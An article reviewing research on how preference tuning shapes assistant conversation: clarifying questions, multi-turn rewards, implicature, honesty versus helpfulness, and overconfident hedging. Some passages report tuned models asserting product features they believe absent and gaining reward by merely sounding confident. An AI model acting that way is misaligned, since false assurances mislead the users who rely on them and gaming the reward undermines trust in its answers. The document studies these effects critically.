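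Users of the two chatbots clarified in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. Users also produced nearly 16 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots. Shaikh and colleagues present both ratios as differences between people and language models, but users naturally make more requests than assistants because their roles differ. MultiWOZ gives a fairer comparison because people play the assistant. They also clarified in 2% of turns, so the logs are not evidence that chatbots clarify less than a human in the same role. The gap in follow-ups is stronger evidence of a difference, because users who talked to a human assistant produced only 1.7 times as many as the assistant. The comparison is still rough, since MultiWOZ conversations concern narrow tasks such as booking a hotel, which need less clarifying than an open request for advice.

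In the log study, chatbots acknowledged what the other person said more often than people did, whereas GPT-3.5 did so less often than people in the earlier staged chats. Much of this conflict probably comes from the definitions. The log study counted repeating part of a request as an acknowledgement, as in "I can help you write a story", while the earlier experiment excluded any message that went on to do something else. The earlier experiment therefore showed a shortage only of short messages that acknowledge and do nothing more.

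The chatbots differed from human assistants most often by supplying more than the user had reasonably asked for, which they did in 45% of turns, against 5% for the humans. Users corrected or reworded their requests in about 23% of turns with a chatbot and 7% with a person. Corrections and rewordings also clustered. In WildChat, users made one at 12% of first opportunities, but once they had, there was a 30% chance that their next message would be another. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures compounding, but it could equally mean that some requests are hard from start to finish.

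RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from the WildChat logs. To select them, a model was trained to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the user would next build on the reply, correct it, ask what it meant, or do none of these. The benchmark keeps the messages on which this model was right and most confident. An assistant passes by asking a follow-up in the first case, by clarifying in the second and third, and by doing neither in the fourth. Seven assistant models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, averaged 23%, compared with 33% for random choice and 24% for an assistant that never asks anything. The seven models passed 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise.

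The result shows that these models hardly ever opened with a question. Whether they should have depends on the answer key, which is open to dispute. The prediction model was only modestly better than chance across all messages (0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One message that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but a list of common causes seems a decent first reply. In another, the user asks for a prediction about a football match, but the likely obstacle was the model's lack of current information.

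Using a similar prediction model to decide when to instruct the smaller Llama 3.1 model to ask a question raised its score to 54%. This is more selective than telling a model to ask questions throughout. But the benchmark's answers also came from this kind of prediction model, so part of the gain reflects the two predictors making similar predictions.

### Models tested in 2026

Much newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant and removed information in two steps. In one example, the first step changed a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications into a request to "work on" the article, keeping the bullet points and the focus. The second step left only "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question on 1.6% of requests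 after the first step and 10.8% after the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.4% and 3.6%.

The low rates after the first step are not necessarily a fault. A request for five bullet points on an article's economic implications is almost certainly a request for a summary, so asking for clarification would waste the user's time. But "Help me work on this article" might mean editing, translating or summarising, and it is hard to defend an assistant that asks for clarification at most one time in nine.

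Prompting had the same drawback as in 2023, but worse. An instruction to ask questions raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, asked them from about 2% to 38% after the first step and 47% after the second. It also raised the rate on complete requests from 1.6% to 43%, so the model barely distinguished requests that needed a question from those that did not. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* attributes the reluctance to ask to training after the first stage, because a prompt can bring the questions back. But a prompt that works shows only that the model can ask. The study did not compare any model before and after preference tuning, and raw Llama 7B already asked too few follow-ups.

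Rates also depend heavily on the setting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models longer office tasks to do as agents and let them ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, but GPT-5.2 successfully completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so the questions may not have caused GPT-5.2's lower success rate, but they weren't enough to make it more successful than Claude.

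Recent results conflict on emotional support, where the first experiments found the widest gap in follow-ups. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advised simulated relatives of people just diagnosed with dementia. All four models wrote at length, talked more than the relatives did and started solving the problem before exploring the situation. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 encouraged people to elaborate more than the older GPT-4o did, and gave less advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly in one study and well in the other, which suggests that the instructions, the simulated users and the scoring matter at least as much as the model.

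*HEART* (2026) used the same collection of emotional-support chats as Shaikh and colleagues did in 2023. Twelve people and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, continued 300 dialogues. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while the people used a wider and more even mix of strategies. Human judges still preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%. (Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second.) The judges saw only the next message in each chat, so we can't tell from their choices which approach would have helped more by the end. Tuning an assistant on such choices would do little to make it vary its approach.

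Asking more clarifying questions could also have a downside for users. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions and then received advice that fit their answers. They felt better understood and more satisfied than the people who got advice straight away. But they also spent less time checking the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, even when the researchers had planted an error that broke one of the stated requirements. They were most likely to miss the error when it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

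## Rating one reply instead of the whole conversation

A clarifying question helps the user only through the better answer it makes possible one or more turns later, and an annotator who compares two candidates for the next reply never sees that answer. To judge the question about the bread dough fairly, the annotator would have to guess what the user will say and how the assistant will respond. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that such guesses are very hard to make.

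Comparing two long conversations takes an annotator far more time than comparing two replies, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *MUSIC* (2025). Widely used preference datasets therefore consist mostly of single exchanges, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. Reward models, and then assistants, learn from these data to favour replies that look good when first read.

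### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant's likeliest reading of a request is right with probability p. If it answers at once and is wrong, the user has to notice, explain and wait for another answer, at a total cost of k. A question costs the user c, and for now assume that it always settles the matter. Answering at once then costs (1 − p)k on average, so asking is better when

c < (1 − p)k

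If k is 0.3 and c is 0.1, as fractions of the value of a right answer, then at p = 0.6 answering at once has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. That is more than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.9, the expected loss from answering is only 0.03, so the assistant should answer. The two losses are equal at p = 1 − c/k, which is two-thirds here. If k were 1, as it might be for a child's dose of medicine, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 0.9.

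Asking only when a request is unclear can work better than always asking or never asking. If half of all requests have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.9, never asking loses an average of 0.075 per request, always asking loses 0.1, and asking only about the p = 0.6 half loses 0.065. Even for unclear requests, asking can do more harm than good if the question often fails to settle the matter. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, and the assistant otherwise falls back on the likeliest reading, asking at p = 0.6 prevents an average loss of 0.096 but adds a loss of 0.1.

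Suppose ten annotators judge the request with p = 0.6, each with their own meaning in mind. The direct answer suits six of them, and the other four would be better off with a question. The group's total loss is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from answering and 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 from asking, so the question is the better reply. A majority vote still goes six to four for the answer, even if all ten foresee exactly how the conversation would go. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.67, then, foresight alone doesn't correct the label, and the developer also has to count how much each person gains or loses.

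### Labels that look ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculated that assistants seldom ask clarifying questions because annotators rate only the next reply. They proposed that annotators answer the clarifying question and see the reply that follows before choosing. They simulated this procedure with real Google queries to which several people had given different answers, using each answer to represent a user who had that meaning in mind. A language model wrote each user's response to the clarifying question, and the assistant then answered. They scored a clarifying question by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, and a direct answer by the share it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer.

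This rule counts how many people benefit, but it puts almost no penalty on asking questions. It ranks a question that raises the share of satisfied users from 90% to 100% above a direct answer, although with the penalties in the worked example, the assistant should simply answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with DPO. They ranked the candidate questions by simulated outcomes in one condition, and in another by the scores of an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million next-reply preferences. Ranking by outcome produced final answers that matched the expected ones more closely, by four to six points on a 100-point scale (32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2). This only partly supports the explanation, because both rankings compared questions with other questions. The experiment shows that the reward model was poor at picking useful questions, but not that it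 scored answers above questions.

Learning when to ask proved harder. With Llama 2, always asking scored 32.8 and never asking scored 21.1. A model that chose when to ask did so on 56% of queries but scored only 24.3, gaining about a quarter as much as always asking did. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity on 53.7% of queries, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate.

Even the gain from always asking may be inflated, because the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out responses that contained the answer word for word, but a paraphrased hint could get through. Always asking raised the score even on unambiguous queries, from 25.4 to 38.3. They read this as a sign that clarifying questions help in general, but leaked hints would produce the same pattern.

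Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, rewarded questions for the information they drew out of the user. Their data paired everyday requests with invented people, such as the owner of a small Brooklyn bistro. GPT-4 was given the person's description and wrote an ideal personalised reply. The assistant, a Mistral 7B model, was given only the request and asked a second model, playing the person, up to three rounds of questions. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each pair and kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable under the original Mistral model. They fine-tuned the assistant on these conversations and its own final replies, then repeated the cycle.

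After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's replies to the original model's on 72% of requests. Better questions explain only part of this improvement, and most of it apparently came from learning to use what the person had said. When the original model wrote the final reply to conversations that the tuned model had conducted, the win rate was only 57%, and it fell to 50% after a third round. When trained on the questions alone, the model lost the ability to answer.

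The ideal replies are also a questionable standard. One tells an astrophysicist preparing for a job interview to expect surprises, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". The letters are a detail from her invented biography, and rewarding an assistant for eliciting such details could teach it to pry.

### Whole conversations as the unit

A developer can have a judge compare two finished conversations instead of estimating what each reply leads to. Shani and colleagues tested this with a teacher model that explains a topic to a student model. Google's Gemini model supplied the preferences by picking the better of two whole lessons according to written criteria.

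Their method scores a reply partway through a lesson by the probability that the lesson, continued from there, would beat a fresh lesson by the same teacher. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a KL penalty as in ordinary RLHF. Shani and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process converges to a teacher that no rival would beat more than half the time, when the KL penalty is included in the comparison.

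They also ran RLHF on whole lessons and on single replies. Gemini picked the lessons from whole-lesson RLHF over those from single-reply RLHF 82% of the time when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time when it had 770 million. The self-competing method beat single-reply RLHF 95% of the time with the larger teacher and 72% with the smaller.

Shani and colleagues also tested labels that look ahead. They played each of two candidate replies forward to the end of the lesson before asking for a preference. Flan-T5, a smaller judge, preferred the teacher trained on these labels to the one trained on next-reply labels in only 48.5% of comparisons, so looking ahead brought no gain. The researchers suggest that a forecast based on the old teacher goes out of date as training changes the teacher. Labels that a developer simulates once, before training starts, could go out of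 date in the same way.

Scoring the whole conversation also doesn't settle whose goal the final score measures. In a second test, the assistant plays a car dealer, and its reward is the price the customer pays. Opening with a very high price can look like a bad reply but still be a good move for the dealer.

*MUSIC* tries to improve the reward model with contrasting continuations of the same conversation. Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the openings of existing conversations twice, playing both parts for up to five turns. In one continuation, the assistant answered the user normally. In the other, a hidden instruction at every turn made it answer a slightly different question. The researchers added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard and mostly single-turn test, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Reasoning improved most, while accuracy on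 ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%. In three-turn conversations where the reward model picked each reply by best-of-N, Gemini 1.5 Pro also preferred the results from the new reward model.

The bad conversations in *MUSIC* are bad at every turn, so a judge who saw only one reply at a time would also have rejected every reply in them. Pairs built from these conversations may train a reward model to detect when an assistant drifts off the subject, but they include no examples of a reply that looks worse at the time and leads to a better conversation.

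### A trial with real users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that includes a simulated future. After each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and the reward for the reply is the average, over several such futures, of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success might be measured by whether the final code passes its tests. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and λ sets how heavily the score penalizes text the user has to read and write. Asking a question therefore adds a penalty, like c in the worked example. A language model also rates interactivity from 0 to 1, which counteracts this penalty and could reward unnecessary questions.

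One of their cases shows the problem with next-reply rewards. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but the function also converts everything to lower case and deletes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The tuned model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code with the unrequested extras to the question. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns added, the question scored far higher.

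Wu and colleagues also trained versions with immediate rewards, including one that used all three ingredients but no future turns. On a document-writing task, the versions with future turns produced better documents, used less text and were more interactive. Little else differed between the versions, so this is the most direct evidence among these studies that the horizon itself matters. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulated users, and the gains in task performance were modest. The reported average gain of 18.5% is a relative improvement over the better of two baselines. In coding, for example, the pass rate rose from 11% to 13%.

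The tuned model also asks more unnecessary questions. On a test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If p is 0.6 for ambiguous requests and 0.9 for clear ones, with the same penalties as before, each extra question lowers the average penalty by 0.02 on an ambiguous request and raises it by 0.07 on a clear one. The extra questions would help overall only if more than about 63% of requests were ambiguous, though a larger penalty for mistakes would lower that share.

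The study then had 201 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the tuned model, the original Llama model, or the original with an instruction to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the tuned model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. The instructed model was the slowest, partly because it kept asking unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another complained that the tuned model asked for information it already had.

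These results show that real users liked the tuned assistant better, and there is no such evidence for the other remedies. They don't show that the longer horizon was the reason, because no participant used a model trained the same way but with an immediate reward. Participants also had to complete at least eight turns, so a question from the assistant was less of a burden to them than it would be to someone who could leave after the first answer.

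A developer can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions without basing the reward on later turns. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with an immediate reward that had two parts, one for writing a marked section of reasoning followed by a marked question, and one for the question's quality as rated by a language model. On simulated travel and restaurant bookings, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. DPO used pairs of conversations in which the model asked for clarification and succeeded in one, but skipped the question and failed in the other. It reached 45.7%, well within the margin of error of the *SpeakRL* result. The reward does not penalise needless questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that it could encourage them in other settings. Because the training conversations all required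 clarification at some point, the model had little chance to learn when not to ask.

| Remedy | Who played the user | What decided the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Match with answers that people had supplied |
| *STaR-GATE* | Mixtral, an open model | GPT-4's preference |
| Shani and colleagues | A small model playing a student | Preferences of Gemini and Flan-T5 |
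| *MUSIC* | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro's preference |
| *CollabLLM*, simulations | GPT-4o-mini | Task scores and a language model's ratings |
| *CollabLLM*, user study | 201 people | Their own ratings and the time they took |
| *SpeakRL* | Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct booking references |

The heavy use of simulated users matters especially for clarifying questions. A simulated user has a definite goal, answers promptly and doesn't get annoyed, so questions seem less of a burden than they are for real users. Simulated users are a poor match for people in other ways too.

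### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well finished assistants perform when a user doesn't say everything at once. They cut 600 complete instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn. In one school maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Each conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the fragments ran out.

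Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in fragments over several messages than when they received the original in a single message. They kept 95% of their performance when they received all the fragments together as a bulleted list, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models were less able or less dependable. Their 90th-percentile score, a measure of what a model can do on a good run, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A model that solved a problem given in pieces on one run would often fail on the next. It tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on its own wrong answer after receiving new facts. Repeating all the user's earlier messages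 at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks only from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for the complete instruction.

Rewarding each reply separately can favour an early answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether preference tuning caused the models to answer too early. All fifteen models were finished assistants, and the researchers did not compare any of them with its own version from before preference tuning. Other parts of training could have produced the same habit, such as example answers to problems that were complete from the start. DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on verifiable rewards, did about as badly as the rest. The simulated user also supplied further fragments even when the assistant didn't ask for them, so a shortage of questions can't fully explain the poor results. OLMo 2, one of the fifteen, has public versions from before and after preference tuning,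 so the direct comparison would be fairly easy to run.

Later studies confirm the drop, but its size depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered questions that required combining several facts. Performance fell by 17% when the models worked from memory, by 11.7% when they could search documents using all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when the search used only the latest message. Laban's team has also repeated the original six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

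The models seem to have the necessary ability but fail to use it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what the model takes them to mean, and proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) worked with five open models, all of which lost at least 31% when instructions arrived in pieces. They got further than the rewriting approach by training the model on its own better behaviour.

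Their first stage taught each model to hold back or ask while information was missing, but by itself it made the models hold back too often. In the second stage, one copy of the model saw all the fragments in a single message, and another saw them one at a time, with its own replies in between. Training moved the second copy's word-by-word probabilities for the final answer closer to the first copy's. On maths problems, again with simulated users, the models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues say that next-turn rewards reinforce the habit of answering too early, but they cite *CollabLLM* for this and did not test it. Their method uses no preference data and could work just as well if the habit came from another part of training.

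## Implied meaning, level of detail and expressed uncertainty

Annotators comparing two replies can see whether each one responds to what the user implied, gives useful information and expresses uncertainty, even though they can't see where the conversation will go. Comparing single replies ought therefore to work fairly well for these norms. Preference tuning seems to help somewhat with implied meaning. Expressed uncertainty is harder, because annotators often can't tell whether a hedge is justified.

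### Reading what a speaker implies

Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work." In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) used 600 exchanges like this one to test whether language models could tell an implied yes from an implied no. They made two copies of each exchange, adding "which means no" to one and "which means yes" to the other. For most models, they counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct copy the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86%.

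Without solved examples in the prompt, the best raw model in each family scored between 51% and 61%. Fine-tuning on dialogue did not help, and neither did fine-tuning on standard language tasks with one fixed instruction per task. Models did much better if their training data had a separate instruction for every example. Among these, ChatGPT and three earlier OpenAI models scored 71% to 72%, and GPT-4 scored 82%. GPT-4 reached the human average when it saw five worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

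The cleanest comparison is between a raw Cohere model and its instruction-tuned version. Without examples, the raw model scored 58.5% and the tuned one 60.2%. After one solved example, the scores rose to 63.0% and 72.8%. The example probably helped by showing the answer format, since examples with random answers worked just as well in a follow-up test.

Ruis and colleagues therefore credit instruction tuning, and their results give little evidence about preference tuning. OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, classify text-davinci-002 as a supervised fine-tuned model and text-davinci-003 as an RLHF model. If that is right, RLHF made the model almost no better at interpreting implicatures. The two models scored 70.6% and 71.2% without examples, and 79.6% and 79.7% with five. The gap was larger only when they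 reasoned in writing, at 80.1% and 83.6%.

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared six open models, each at three stages of training. In one of their dialogues, someone asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague either admits to having slacked off lately or says, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the colleague means by one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 judged the DPO version's explanations better than the supervised version's in 55% to 92% of comparisons across the six models. Human annotators largely agreed with its choices on a small sample.

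This is direct evidence for preference tuning, but the task also rewards good writing, which preference tuning tends to improve. Ruis's yes-or-no test would largely avoid this problem, but Yu and colleagues report its results only for raw models. The raw OLMo 2 models scored 71 to 76%, about as well as OpenAI's tuned models did in 2022. Better pretraining apparently now provides much of what once required instruction tuning, so preference tuning has less to add.

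Preference tuning may also help a model make itself understood. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), one model instructs another in a building task. Supervised fine-tuning often made the instructing model slightly worse, and DPO brought its performance back up with some types of partner. But the preference data came from GPT-4.1-mini, so the result doesn't show that ordinary annotators' choices would have the same effect.

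### Truth and usefulness to the listener

People often say something slightly false because it is more useful. Someone who asks the time usually gets an answer rounded to five minutes, unless they are setting a watch. In Grice's terms, this is a conflict between the maxims of quality and relation. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) studies this conflict with a game in which the model is a guide who helps tourists choose tasty mushrooms.

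Each mushroom's colour and pattern add to or subtract from its taste, and the guide may tell the tourist the value of one feature. Suppose spots are worth +1 and red 0, and the best mushroom available is red with spots. "Spots are +1" is true and useful, "Red is 0" is true but useless, and "Spots are +2" is false but still leads the tourist to the best mushroom. The table gives the percentage of messages that were true and the percentage that were useful. The last two columns are for models that reasoned in writing before they answered.

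| Model | True | Useful | True, with reasoning | Useful, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, raw | 41 | 51 | 56 | 87 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 59 | 74 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 63 | 61 | 55 | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 91 | 72 | 57 | 83 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF improves both honesty and helpfulness. Their results support this for immediate answers, but when the models reasoned first, the tuned versions were more useful and hardly more truthful. Most of the false messages from these tuned versions were useful (90% for Llama and 81% for Mixtral). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the tuned models' immediate answers for breaking the required format.

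A second experiment forced a choice between the two values. The guide could either say a given sentence, which might be false but useful or true but misleading, or stay silent. Liu and colleagues modelled the guide's choice as maximising

λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

and estimated λ from the answers. For immediate answers, λ fell from 1.00 in raw Mixtral to 0.08 in the tuned version. They call this more balanced, but it is closer to a swing from one extreme to the other. Tuned Llama 2 stayed silent every time, which is perfectly honest and of no use to the tourist. When it reasoned first, it did speak, but only 31% of the sentences it endorsed were true, compared with 30% for the raw model.

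RLHF can also make a model much less truthful if the reward favours immediate user satisfaction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a Llama 3 8B shopping assistant before and after this kind of RLHF. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant was only sometimes told whether the cheapest product had it. When it wasn't told, it claimed that the product had the feature 21% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards, while the share of replies that left the matter uncertain fell from 62% to 10%. Even when it was told that the feature was absent, false claims rose from 12% to 68%.

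Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had diverged from those beliefs, so it had not simply become confused about the facts. Their experiment isolates the effect of RLHF better than the mushroom game does, but it uses a narrower reward than a general chat assistant would normally have. The two results are compatible if the effect of RLHF depends on whether the people or models giving feedback can detect a false claim.

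### How a dislike of hedging becomes overconfidence

Annotators disliked hedged replies in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 4.5% of chosen replies and 5.0% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so plain statements did better than emphatic ones. When one reply was hedged and the other plain, the hedged reply won 9% less often. These figures don't control for content, so some hedged replies may have lost because they were worse answers.

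A preference of this size can still matter after optimisation. Suppose plain replies are preferred to hedged ones 54.5% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. A reward model that fits those choices will score plain replies 0.18 higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal tuned model's odds of hedging will be about a sixth of the reference model's. If the reference model hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the tuned model would hedge 40% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. A hedge would then be a stronger sign of a wrong answer than before, but most wrong answers would not be hedged.

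The open reward model had a much stronger bias than its training labels. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, confident wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, plain wording would beat hedged wording 99.7% of the time. These very short answers may be unlike most of the replies the model was trained on, which could exaggerate the gap in scores.

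*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same reply, one with an added confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. An assistant trained on such a reward model can earn a higher reward by sounding sure, without improving its answers.

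OpenAI's older models fit this account. When Zhou and colleagues prompted them to express their certainty, the base and supervised fine-tuned models hedged more often than they stressed confidence, while text-davinci-003 did the reverse. Across the nine publicly available models the researchers tested in 2023, 47% of the answers expressing confidence were wrong.

The bias starts before preference tuning, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four instruction-tuning datasets and found more certainty than doubt in three. It also cites earlier work in which a model's numerical statements of confidence matched its accuracy more closely after RLHF.

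Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. PPO reduced this error in 9 of 12 tests of Llama 3 8B. It increased the error in 5 of 6 tests of Mistral 7B answering without written reasoning, by less than two percentage points each time.

A model's calibration error can fall even as its confidence rises, if its accuracy rises more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, PPO raised Llama 3's accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and reduced its calibration error from 20.8 to 17.3 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%, because it equals accuracy plus calibration error in that case. Most of the overconfidence was therefore already present before RLHF, at least in this model.

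### What users make of a plain answer

Users tend to take an unhedged answer as a confident one, as Grice's maxim of quality would predict, since cooperative speakers don't assert things without adequate evidence. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answers. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was plain or expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model can therefore mislead people about its confidence without ever mentioning it.

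Overconfidence also had a more lasting effect than excessive caution. In a 50-round version of the game, participants saw the full answers and found out after each round whether they had been right to rely on them. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident wrong answers, and another saw five correct answers with needless hedges. In rounds where the wording matched the accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%. The groups were small, and results from a trivia game may not apply to situations such as asking for medical advice.

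### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One gives the reward model further training on replies with confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a reply one point below average, the signs reverse. The method relies on the reward model to recognise a good answer, so if a fluent falsehood scores above average, the correction rewards the assistant for stating high confidence in it.

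The second correction cut Llama 3's calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 17.3 points to 4.6, with no loss of accuracy. But the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly any better than before. With or without the correction, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The correction mostly lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so it gives users a better idea of how often the model is right but little more help in deciding which answers to check.

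Two studies illustrate the difficulty of matching a model's expressed confidence to its accuracy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified internal components that inflate a model's stated confidence, and found that they respond to the answer the model has settled on, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The study did not compare training stages, so it can't show whether preference tuning created these components. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a finished reply with hedging words that match a given level of confidence. This could fix the wording without retraining the assistant, but it still needs a reliable estimate of confidence.

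Results for numerical scores may not apply to ordinary hedging, since few users ask for a confidence score. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares numerical scores, hedging words and refusals to answer, and still describes overconfidence as an established finding.

### Detail and tone

A true answer can give too little detail or too much. When Ruis and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, "Have you seen my phone?", it replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone." A helpful person would have said where it was. The opposite fault was more common in the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, where chatbots often supplied more than the user had asked for. The mushroom game can't show whether preference tuning makes either fault worse, because every message contained exactly one feature. Reward models generally score long replies higher, which suggests that preference tuning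 encourages excess, but whether the detail fits the listener is a separate question.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracks models' tone through preference tuning. In the test, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The model sees the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which softens the verdict without hiding it.

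Murthy and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to informing the listener and to being kind. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. The estimated weight on kindness was higher after training on HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, than after training on the AI-labelled UltraFeedback. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model mattered more than the dataset or the algorithm, and the weight on informing stayed higher for Qwen than for Llama throughout.

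They also estimated the balance between kindness and information that a speaker wants to convey to the listener, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. After PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset scored about 0.7. People scored 0.49 when told to be informative and about 0.37 when told to be kind, so the tuned models seemed blunter than people by this measure.

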